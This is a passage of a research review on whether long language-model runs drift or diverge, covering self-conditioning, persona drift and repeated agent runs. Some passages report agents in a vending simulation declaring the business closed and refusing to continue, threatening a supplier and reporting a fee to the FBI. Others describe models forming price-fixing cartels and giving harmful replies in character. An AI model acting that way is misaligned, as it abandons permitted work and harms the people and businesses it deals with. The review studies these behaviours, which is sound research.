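The best-known experiment on self-conditioning uses a task that requires little planning or knowledge. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

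All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The error rate per turn rose as the task went on, so this fall wasn't only the effect of a constant error rate compounding, as in LeCun's formula. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the rise doesn't come from old mistakes being carried forward.

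The drop in accuracy could have come from the model's earlier errors or from the growing length of the context. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors.

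Larger models performed much better over long histories. Three with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so size did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability as learning from examples in a prompt, which larger models do better. A history full of mistakes would then be evidence that the writer is error-prone.

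Removing earlier turns from the context, so that the model no longer saw its old answers, reduced self-conditioning. Telling the model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem.

A preregistered experiment on GPT-3.5, a much older model, gives a rough idea of how many earlier errors it takes to make a model produce more. The experimenter placed up to ten wrong answers in the model's earlier turns and then asked another easy question, such as whether apples are red or blue. With seven of the ten sets of instructions, it took at least three wrong answers to bring the error rate above 10%, and after ten it was about 70%. With instructions to stay consistent with earlier answers, the error rate passed 90% after four. These are corrected figures, because a serious bug distorted those first published.

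This rise is slow at first and then steep, unlike that of a Pólya urn. An urn that starts with almost no "error" balls and reaches 70% "error" balls after ten errors would already have reached about 30% after two. If the shape holds for histories that mix right and wrong answers, a run could recover from an occasional mistake but keep making mistakes after a cluster of them. The experiment didn't test mixed histories, though, and a model that is usually right would almost never produce ten errors in a row. With an independent 5% chance of error on each question, the probability of ten straight errors is about one in ten trillion.

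*Pigeonholing* (2026) adds that early mistakes can mislead a model even on problems it normally gets right. For Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on a problem with no errors in the context had a correlation of 0.38 with accuracy on the same problem after two errors, and of 0.06 after ten. The correlation was higher for Qwen2.5-3B (0.31 after ten errors) and for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73 after two).

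### A wrong number that never goes away

Errors can persist without the error rate rising. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model wrote the number of records so far, copied a code, added two numbers and flagged any code it had seen before.

Over 20 ledgers, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count in one of the model's earlier lines by ten. In all 20 ledgers, the model went on counting from the wrong number and was still off by ten 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message came with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 ledgers.

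Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the model made no further errors in the uncorrected ledgers, since it correctly added one each time. So a single early error can leave a permanent difference between two runs without making either run more error-prone. The difference persists, as the second premise requires, but it stays at ten and doesn't grow.

The clean count suggests that self-conditioning has little effect when the first error is rare enough. However, a simple count is much easier than a running total with a lookup at every turn. The model also lost count in all 20 ledgers when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each step, and on one of the two test machines, 63% of its lines had the wrong number.

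Serval also found late errors that the model's own mistakes probably don't explain. In the second half of the task, the model became worse at recognising repeated codes, even at steps with no earlier error of any kind. On one machine, the error rate rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors are too few to measure the rise well. Still, performance can decline late in a run for reasons other than earlier mistakes, such as having more codes to confuse.

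### Do reasoning models escape?

Sinha and colleagues found that letting a model reason before each answer removed self-conditioning on their task. With reasoning on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, and the software dropped old reasoning from the context, so each turn was close to a fresh start. Training that rewards correct answers rather than likely text may also have helped.

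Reasoning protects less when the earlier mistake is in the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asked them to check each one before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from other models. On a set of number puzzles, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 78% to 42% and Nemotron-32B's from 80% to 57%. GPT-5, which they tested only on competition mathematics, lost about six percentage points on two sets of problems and roughly none on two others.

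Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't prevent the fall. In the number puzzles, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were, which suggests that models can reject a draft and still follow its approach.

Cheng and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers several times. Its average accuracy gradually declined, whereas taking a majority vote among separate attempts, which could not influence each other, improved it.

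An error in the middle of a chain of reasoning often does less damage. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning and made it continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without correcting it in another 45%. The error led to a wrong answer in the remaining 28%, or in 43% according to a simpler method of classification. Texts that have diverged can therefore converge again, at least when the question has a right answer.

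### Real conversations

Planted errors help identify causes, but they aren't part of ordinary use. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real chatbot conversations, keeping all the user's messages but replacing every earlier reply with a short placeholder. Four models, including GPT-5.2, then answered the user's next message, and GPT-5 compared each answer with one written from the full conversation.

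Removing the model's earlier replies lowered the quality of its answers modestly and left them about equally on topic. The drop was modest partly because about 36% of users' messages could be answered without any of the earlier conversation. But removing the users' earlier messages as well made the answers much worse. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked better than the full text.

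In this main test, the earlier replies came from the recorded conversations, so another model had written most of them. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own earlier replies, and the models often answered about as well without seeing those replies as with them.

They also searched for cases where an earlier reply harmed a later one, which they call context pollution. In one case, a user asked for code that grouped data by one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that made sense only for the first method, which introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code.

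A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, looked for such cases in 729 of GPT-5.2's replies and found them in 104, or 14.3%. At least one appeared in 59 of the 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. In other common cases, it reused code incorrectly or repeated invented facts.

To rule out length as the cause, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with equally long passages from Wikipedia or unrelated code and generated new answers. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is limited evidence, because unrelated text contains no mistaken setting to carry over, and some cases might also have disappeared on a simple rerun with the original history. In one conversation, GPT-5.2 treated the irrelevant filler as its own work and apologised for it, writing that "something clearly went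 wrong in my earlier replies".

The 14% figure shows that harmful self-following is a normal part of using a recent model, but not whether the problem builds up. For example, a model that reuses an old setting once and then accepts a correction shows context pollution, but its behaviour returns to normal.

### Refusals and flattery

*Old Habits Die Hard*, by Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), examines something closer to what most people mean by behaviour than error rates and coding mistakes. They looked at whether a model that had just refused a request was more likely to refuse the next one, and did the same for sycophancy (going along with a user's suggestion) and for wrong answers to factual questions. They ran 100 conversations for each combination of three models and six datasets.

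In one set of requests that many models refuse, the refusal rate was 90% after a refusal and 33% after a non-refusal. This gap does not by itself show that models follow their own earlier refusals, because Simhi and colleagues had arranged the questions so that each was similar to the one before. A model that judged every request separately would also refuse several in a row if the dangerous ones were grouped together.

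The paper reports two checks for this problem. In the first, shuffling the questions so that the topics changed at random removed most of the effect. The second, run only on Llama-3.1-8B, held the question fixed and compared the model's replies after different behaviour in the previous turn. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a behaviour appeared if it had also appeared in the previous turn. These gaps are calculated from the probabilities in the paper.

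| Behaviour | Similar questions, three models | Same question, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, first dataset | 57 | 17 |
| Refusal, second dataset | 59 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 33 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 14 | 13 |
| Wrong answers, first dataset | 13 | 3 |
| Wrong answers, second dataset | 12 | 3 |

Simhi and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent, and the gaps are positive in both. But the refusal gap shrinks to less than a third of its original size, while a larger share of the sycophancy gap remains. The columns aren't strictly comparable, since the second covers one model and only questions that it answered in different ways. Still, the similarity of neighbouring questions probably explains much of the apparent persistence of refusal.

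The size of the gap also determines how long a chance difference between runs lasts. If only the previous turn matters, a gap of 57 points shrinks to 57% of its size with every turn, to 32 points after two turns and under half a point after ten. A gap of 17 points would fall below one point by the third turn. Simhi and colleagues found that the second and third most recent turns also have some influence, though much less than the latest, so the real decline would be slower. Even so, if two runs differed because one happened to refuse, the difference would fade after a few turns.

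Simhi and colleagues studied models' internal states and describe a conversation as trapping the model geometrically. They averaged the states at the start of refusals, did the same for other replies, and measured the angle between the two averages. They repeated this for the other behaviours. The angle was widest for refusals, at up to 67 degrees, and as small as 6 degrees for wrong answers. Across the models and datasets, behaviours with wider angles tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.78.

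The word "trap" seems too strong. Shuffling the topics removed most of the persistence but left the angles about the same. A clear internal difference between refusing and complying therefore isn't enough to keep a model refusing.

### Consistency, mistakes and character

A model is often right to follow its own earlier output. Serval's task required the model to continue its own count, and it could only recover the true number by counting all the records again. A programmer who sticks to an arbitrary naming convention is better than one who changes conventions in every file. In the imagined review of a novel, the author would want the reviewer to apply the same standard in chapter 30 as in chapter 1. A test that only measures whether behaviour persists will count all of these cases as self-reinforcement.

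Consistency is a fault when it overrides better information, as when a user asks for something new and gets more of the same. But even sensible consistency can make runs diverge, as it does with the two imagined reviewers. The argument about long runs depends only on an accidental choice persisting and growing, not on whether the persistence is a fault.

The claim that a model's mistakes also change its character is harder to defend. A model that sees a wrong sum and produces another has continued a pattern in its answers, but it hasn't necessarily become careless in general, let alone acquired different aims. Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to a drift "toward a personality that makes errors", but their task measured only arithmetic. None of these experiments tested whether a model that had become less accurate also became harsher, more deceptive or less willing to accept correction.

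The limited evidence on values suggests weaker effects. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations for moral judgements about healthcare, either in one continuous session or in a fresh session for each scenario. The largest average shift on any question was 0.39 points on the rating scale. Some models' ratings rose on certain questions and fell on others, and no model's ratings moved consistently in one direction. A model's earlier moral judgements therefore seem to have had little effect on the average of its later ones, although shifts in opposite directions in different sessions could have cancelled out.

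## Evidence that runs of one model grow apart

To test the argument's conclusion, researchers have to run one model many times from the same starting point and compare the runs, ideally at several stages. Comparing them only at the end can't show whether the differences kept growing or appeared early and then stayed the same size. Most studies of repeated runs compare only the endings, and usually only whether the model completed its task.

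### Successes and failures on the same task

An agent often succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) investigates what separates the successful runs from the failed ones. It uses records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents complete office and programming tasks with software such as email, calendars and online shops. Twenty-two models, the strongest being Claude Opus 4.5, attempted 108 tasks three times each. Tasks took about 20 rounds of tool use on average.

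Lee had all three runs for 2,286 pairs of model and task. The model failed all three runs in 65% of these pairs, succeeded in all three in 12.5%, and had mixed outcomes in the other 22.5%, or 515 pairs. Since the model and the task are the same within a pair, neither can explain why one run succeeded and another failed.

Lee asked whether the successful runs had kept closer to the usual way of doing the task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, counting only runs by models from other families so that a model's own successes couldn't affect the list. A run's score is then

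|T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

where T is the set of tools the run used and C is the usual set. If the usual set has three tools, and a run uses two of them plus two others, it scores 2/5, or 0.4. The order of the calls makes no difference.

Successful runs stayed closer to the usual tools than failed runs of the same model on the same task, scoring 0.060 higher on average. In Lee's statistical model, this gap corresponds to a chance of success 5 percentage points higher. The gap remained after several checks, including an adjustment for run length. But in about 40% of the pairs, the successful runs were no closer to the usual tools than the failed ones, so tool choice leaves much of the difference in outcomes unexplained.

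The scores of the three runs had an average standard deviation of 0.109 in mixed pairs and 0.086 in pairs where the model always succeeded, so agents vary their approach nearly as much on tasks they always complete as on tasks they sometimes fail.

### When the gap appears

Lee also measured the gap at five points along the runs. The last column gives the chance of a gap at least this large if successful and failed runs didn't really differ.

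| Share of the run completed | Gap in score | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 74% |
| 25% | 0.011 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.012 | 9% |
| 75% | 0.015 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.039 | under 0.01% |

Lee could not detect a gap at the halfway point, and concludes that runs drift gradually from the usual path instead of failing through one early mistake. Results from the 222 mixed pairs where the three runs didn't all begin with the same tool support this. Runs that began with the less common tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, about as often as expected if the first tool made no difference.

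The table is weaker evidence for gradual growth than it first appears, because the gap barely changes between 25% and 75% of the way through, and more than half of it appears in the last quarter. Some of that late rise may be a result of failure rather than a cause, since an agent that finishes a job must use tools such as the one that saves the final file, while an agent that gets stuck may never reach them.

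In Lee's own example, a model had to collect data about a software project and save it to a file. A successful run took six steps. A failed run made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page in a different format, made 32 more calls outside the usual set and never wrote the file. This looks more like a sudden split than a gradual drift. Comparing runs at equal percentages of their length is also a problem here, because the split came at the end of the short run but only about 15% of the way through the long one.

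The timing analysis also leaves out runs with fewer than four tool calls, which may include agents that went wrong almost immediately. Its final gap is 0.039, compared with 0.060 in the main analysis, so very short runs may account for part of that larger gap.

Two further findings count against steady compounding. Lee found no relation between when a run first strayed from the usual path and whether it succeeded. If each departure led to more, runs that strayed early would have longer to go wrong and should fail more often. The gap between successful and failed runs was also somewhat smaller on longer tasks, perhaps, as Lee suggests, because those tasks offer more chances to recover.

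### Does one unusual call cause the next?

Lee's evidence for self-reinforcement comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls in the mixed-outcome runs. A call is off-path if its tool is outside the usual set. Calls were off-path 22.7 percentage points more often after an off-path call than after an on-path call, an increase that more than doubles the baseline rate of 18.1%. The difference was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 points in successful runs.

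A hard stretch of the task could produce the same pattern. If a spreadsheet won't open with the usual tool, the agent may convert the file, inspect the result and search for instructions. These three consecutive off-path calls share a cause, and the agent would probably have made the second and third even if it had skipped the first. Repetition also creates clusters, as when an agent reads ten messages in a row with an unusual tool and each call counts as off-path. Lee found that agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded.

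Lee's estimate compares calls within each run, so it isn't inflated by runs that use unusual tools throughout. It can't rule out the effect of a difficulty that lasts for several calls. Ruling that out would take a branching experiment. Lee proposes a related one, in which some copies of a run would be nudged towards the usual tools three-quarters of the way through. Lee also acknowledges that something unobserved could cause both unusual tool use and failure. For example, a model that misreads the instructions at the start of a run might choose unusual tools and also give the wrong answer.

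Even if the whole effect is causal, it fades quickly, as the effect of a refusal did in the conversations that Simhi and colleagues studied. If only the latest call matters, the 22.7-point effect shrinks to about 5 points at the second step and 1 at the third, and one off-path call leads to about 0.3 extra off-path calls in total. Some runs might still differ from others in a more lasting way, but the 22.7-point estimate comes from a comparison within runs, which removes those differences.

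Lee estimates that a monitor could help by restarting the third of runs with the lowest scores three-quarters of the way through. The success rate for those runs would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points. Lee didn't restart any runs to get this figure, and assumed that restarted runs would score as high as successful ones. But a restarted run could fail again. The average success rate in the mixed pairs is about 49%, so a plain restart might gain only four or five points. The calculation also covers only tasks that the model sometimes solves, and in practice those tasks wouldn't be known in advance.

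### Early splits and late failures

Lee's account of gradual divergence seems to conflict with another study of repeated runs, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026). Mehta gave four models 200 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents could search for an article, open it or give a final answer. Each model attempted each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total, and a typical run took four or five steps. The ten runs of a question followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

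Llama's runs had split by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. A second measure in the paper shows much earlier splits, with only 27% of pairs of Llama runs and 74% of pairs of Claude runs still matching at the second step. The two measures must count different things, because if all ten Claude runs agree on at least 94% of questions, at least 94% of pairs must match. Perhaps only one measure counts differently worded searches as different actions. Llama's runs split sooner than Claude's by both measures.

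Both studies can be right, because Mehta recorded when runs first differed, while Lee recorded when successful runs began to look different from failed ones. One agent may look up a film first and another its director, and both may find the answer. Lee's runs also often split at the first call, and the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied usually split within the first 1% of a run. Mehta likewise found that agreement at the second step barely predicted whether the model's most common answer would be right, scoring between 0.49 and 0.60 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The step numbers aren't comparable, since the second step is nearly halfway through one of Mehta's runs but only a tenth of the way through a typical Toolathlon task.

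Questions that took more steps also produced more varied runs. The correlation between the average number of steps and the number of different sequences ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across models. This would be expected even without feedback, because every step is another chance for runs to split. Hard questions probably also need more steps and lead to more guessing.

Length alone doesn't determine how much runs vary. Mehta also ran the four models five times each on 50 programming tasks. Claude averaged 53 steps and GPT-5 averaged 10.5, but Claude's step count varied less between runs relative to its mean, with a standard deviation of 18% compared with 30% for GPT-5.

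Models tended to be less accurate on questions where their runs varied more. They were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where their ten runs followed at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they followed at least four. Question difficulty explains part of this difference. After Mehta adjusted for it, the link between variation and accuracy remained clear for Gemini, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

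In a small test with 20 questions, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average number of different sequences in five runs from 2.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy stayed at 82%. Many of the extra differences must therefore have been harmless, or have helped about as often as they hurt.

Most runs also shared many errors, so these errors added nothing to the spread between runs. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two points, because the runs often agreed on the same wrong answer. For Claude, 61% of errors were on questions where its runs followed at most two sequences.

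### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The best-known evidence that length makes a model less consistent comes from Hägele and colleagues. They collected at least 30 attempts at most questions and calculated the share of the error that came from variance, the part that differs between attempts:

Error-incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance)

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues measured how inconsistent models' errors are, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all of which are now several generations old. Their measure is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way and 1 if the errors have no common direction. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used the probabilities that models assigned to the options. For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

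The variance share was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer, and on programming tasks where they took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had a higher variance share than shorter attempts. The same was true of attempts at programming tasks with more actions. Accuracy was similar in the longer and shorter halves.

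Variance can make up a higher share of the error even when attempts don't differ more. Suppose one question has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1, and another has 0.1 for both. Variance makes up 20% of the error on the first and 50% on the second, although the attempts are equally spread out. RobertM (2026) makes a similar point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model that is almost never wrong would still count as highly incoherent if its few errors were nearly all variance. This objection matters less for attempts at the same question. Accuracy hardly differed there, so a higher share probably does reflect more variance.

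It is still unclear whether the extra reasoning caused the variance. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. This would be a property of the question, and the pattern would appear even if small differences never grew. The causation could also be reversed, with the model reasoning for longer on attempts where no single answer happens to be much more likely than the others. A random choice between two answers at the end would then produce high variance, even if the earlier text had contributed little.

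Another of the paper's results supports this doubt. When Hägele and colleagues raised the setting that controls the models' reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If every additional token amplified earlier differences, the share should have risen. They suggest that models use the extra tokens to go back and correct mistakes, which would mean that longer reasoning can also reduce differences between runs, as well as giving them time to grow.

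The multiple-choice attempts didn't all begin identically either. Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each, so some of the variance comes from the prompts.

The closest they came to a direct test was with small models they trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The models then continued from their own predictions. The variance share rose with every step, though it levelled off in the smaller models, which went off course and stopped making progress. This is a suitable way to test for growing spread because it measures the same process at successive stages. But as the runs approach the lowest point, the error common to all of them shrinks, so the variance share can rise even if the runs aren't moving apart. They also started the runs from several different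 positions.

Hägele and colleagues argue that variance usually accumulates along a run unless something corrects it, but they did not test this mechanism. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that their single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes. In a reply to RobertM's post, someone who worked on the Hägele study said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and distinguished it from whether errors within one transcript resemble each other. Self-reinforcement concerns errors within a transcript, so the study doesn't measure it.

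### Five attempts at one business

Some of the most dramatic differences between runs appear in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. The agent emails suppliers, sets prices, restocks the machine through a helper program and pays a $2 daily fee. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) ran each model five times for up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens.

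The table shows net worth at the end and the number of items sold, for six of the models.

| Model | Average net worth | Lowest | Average items sold | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

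In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock and daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, it never managed to stock the machine. It declared the business closed, reported the ongoing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime, and then spent hundreds of messages refusing to continue.

Many failed runs began with the same mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived, so the helper program reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent treated the error as a sign of a serious problem. One Claude 3.5 Haiku run accused its supplier of keeping the money and sent daily threats, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini run described its commands in words instead of issuing them.

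These cases look like lock-in. The agent could read only the last 30,000 tokens, plus any notes it looked up, so the original mistake must have left the context long before the runs ended. The behaviour continued because the agent kept writing messages of the same kind. Similarly, in the urn model with a limited memory, a run that copies only its recent replies can settle permanently into one of them.

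A derailed run could still recover, though. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run declared that its business had failed and did nothing useful for more than 700 messages. It then began writing a story about itself, in which the agent checked its email again. From the date on a message, it worked out that it had tried to restock before the goods arrived, and it went back to selling them. Backlund and Petersson write that derailed agents rarely recover, but don't count how many did.

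A growing gap in money between runs is poor evidence of a growing gap in behaviour, because the simulation adds up daily profits and losses. If one run stops trading on day 18 and loses $2 a day while another earns $10 a day, they will be $1,200 further apart after another 100 days, even though their daily behaviour differs no more than it did on day 18. Backlund and Petersson also didn't replay runs from the failed delivery, which would have shown how often the same model panics and how often it waits.

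Newer models do much better. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record average balance of $11,182 in August. The Japanese site TechFeed adds that this is an average of five runs and that a run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Epoch AI gives an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show whether the runs have become more alike.

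### Conduct and values

Nearly all this evidence concerns whether an agent finishes a task, answers correctly or makes money. An agent may be just as honest and willing to accept correction in a run that fails as in one that succeeds. Only a few results concern how a model treats people or what it claims to want.

Hägele and colleagues asked models about topics such as self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their goals. The variance share again rose with the length of the reasoning. When the models answered in their own words, the answers also differed more in content on questions that led to longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked one question about being disconnected. Each reply was a fresh answer to a single question, so these results show that a model's stated values can vary, but not that the differences grow during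 a long run.

In business simulations, runs of the same model differed in whether they formed price-fixing cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* gives the figure for Opus 4.8 as 4 of 12. These counts don't show whether the runs developed different characters or all had the same chance of forming a cartel. They also aren't strong evidence that the two models differ, since two models with identical tendencies would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

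Andon Labs has also had AI models run radio stations, one station per model. A single run can't show how much of a station's character is typical of its model and how much is due to chance. If the cartel figures are treated as probabilities, comparing one run of each model would show no difference 42% of the time, and would make Opus 4.8 look like the only price-fixer 8% of the time. Mehta found that even with 200 questions, testing each model once per question put the four models in the wrong order 29% of the time. Running several stations with the same model and starting instructions would give a much better idea of the role of chance.

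## Drift that all runs share

A model's behaviour can change a great deal over a long run for reasons that have little to do with chance. Talking about a user's grief may make almost every run more emotional, and reading a long political book may move the answers in almost every run towards the author's views. Shared drift of this kind is the main alternative to explaining the change by early chance. If this explanation is right, the model and the subject determine most of the change, and a second run from the same start would change in much the same way.

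### What would tell drift from spread

Shared drift changes the average score across runs. The average can shift without any change in the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differ, and the standard deviation can grow while the average stays the same. Shared drift can even make runs more alike, as when runs that began in different tones all end by exchanging farewells.

An average can fall even when most runs have not changed. A two-point fall could mean that every run fell by two points, which is drift that all runs share, or that a fifth of the runs fell by ten while the rest stayed the same.

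If all runs share a common drift, final scores should differ much more between prompts than between runs of one prompt. Experiments that run each prompt only once can't separate these two sources of variation. Most experiments on drift either do this or report only averages, so they are much better at detecting drift than at ruling out spread between runs.

### Away from the assistant

Developers train chatbots to act as a helpful assistant, but the same models can also play other characters, such as a pirate or a ghost. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how far a model has moved from the assistant towards other characters. The study covered Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, which have 27 to 70 billion parameters.

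They told each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a hive. Each character answered 240 questions under five versions of its instructions, which gave 1,200 replies. As the model wrote, they recorded its activations, which are the numbers inside the network, and averaged them over the replies that fitted the character. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies. The axis is the direction

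v = (average for the ordinary assistant) − (average over all the characters)

A reply's position on the axis is its projection onto v, which is high when the activations resemble those of the ordinary assistant. The axis closely matches the main dimension along which the characters differ, which in all three models runs from figures such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants.

The direction also affects what the models do. Prompts that told a model to play a harmful character got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end made these prompts work much less often. Pushing the other way made models identify more fully with the roles they played. For example, Qwen 3, playing an economist, wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

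Lu and colleagues had another AI play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns, covering 20 topics for each of five invented users. On average, the models stayed close to the assistant in coding and writing but moved far from it in therapy and philosophy. This happened in all three models, whichever of three AI systems played the user. This consistency is good evidence that the subject determines how far a model drifts on average. Because each conversation had its own topic, the results don't show how much two runs of the same conversation would differ.

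Lu and colleagues then tried to predict a reply's position from the user's latest message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. If so, an early random difference would soon stop affecting the model's replies unless it changed what the user said later.

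Two things weaken this conclusion. The messages seem to have come from all four kinds of conversation, so much of their predictive power could reflect the difference between therapy and coding. And, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the user's messages depend on the earlier conversation, which may have some of its effect through them.

Drift along the axis away from the assistant can make harmful replies more likely. In another test, a model first answered a harmless question in character and then received a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel at a similar distance. Lu and colleagues prevented this drift by adding back some of v whenever the projection fell below a set minimum. This cut harmful replies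 to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

### After hours of coding

Agent sessions often run longer than fifteen turns. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding-agent sessions, each with 28 to 2,484 user messages, from 29 volunteers. They copied the context at several points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, so the original session was unaffected. In a new chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python.

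The control runs asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length as the real session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. A positive gap means the session's content, not just its length, made the answer sound less like the usual assistant.

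In a test of 23 models on one session with 9,643 agent steps, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. In a later extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and near zero for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

This finding and the stability that Lu and colleagues found in coding conversations may both hold, because Lu and colleagues measured the model while it was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question. A model could keep coding in its usual manner and still become freer in what it says about its tastes. The models also kept identifying themselves as AI, so the change was mainly in tone and expressed preferences.

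Several results fit shared drift better than compounding differences. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards, whereas compounding should have made it grow. Giving the model parts of the session in shuffled order, or a different session altogether, produced a similar shift, so the exact history seems to matter less than whether it is real coding work. Qwen3-32B also shifted in all 57 sessions, as expected if all runs share the drift.

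Compaction, which replaces old context with a summary, made little difference on average. Over 169 compactions, the mean change in the gap was −0.03, well within the 0.08 limit that Ding and colleagues had set in advance for a negligible effect. Increases in some sessions could have cancelled out decreases in others, and in the session they studied most closely, drift rose about as often as it fell. Compaction therefore doesn't remove this drift, but it might still make individual runs more or less alike.

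The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge gave an average gap of 0.165 across the sessions. Judges from five model families disagreed about whether the gap was positive, and their combined estimate was only about 1% of the scale. They agreed better on which models drifted more.

The most important limitation for the argument about long runs is that Claude wrote the session that all 23 models read. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that drift caused by a model's own transcripts "remains untested" for all of them. Some of the models may simply have picked up Claude's style, as the shopping agents described earlier adopted each other's query lengths. The models might drift more or less if each read its own work.

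A short exchange reminding the model that it is an AI without preferences brought nearly all scores close to the maximum. The reminder may not have reversed anything specific to the session, because it also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted.

### Reading and persuasion

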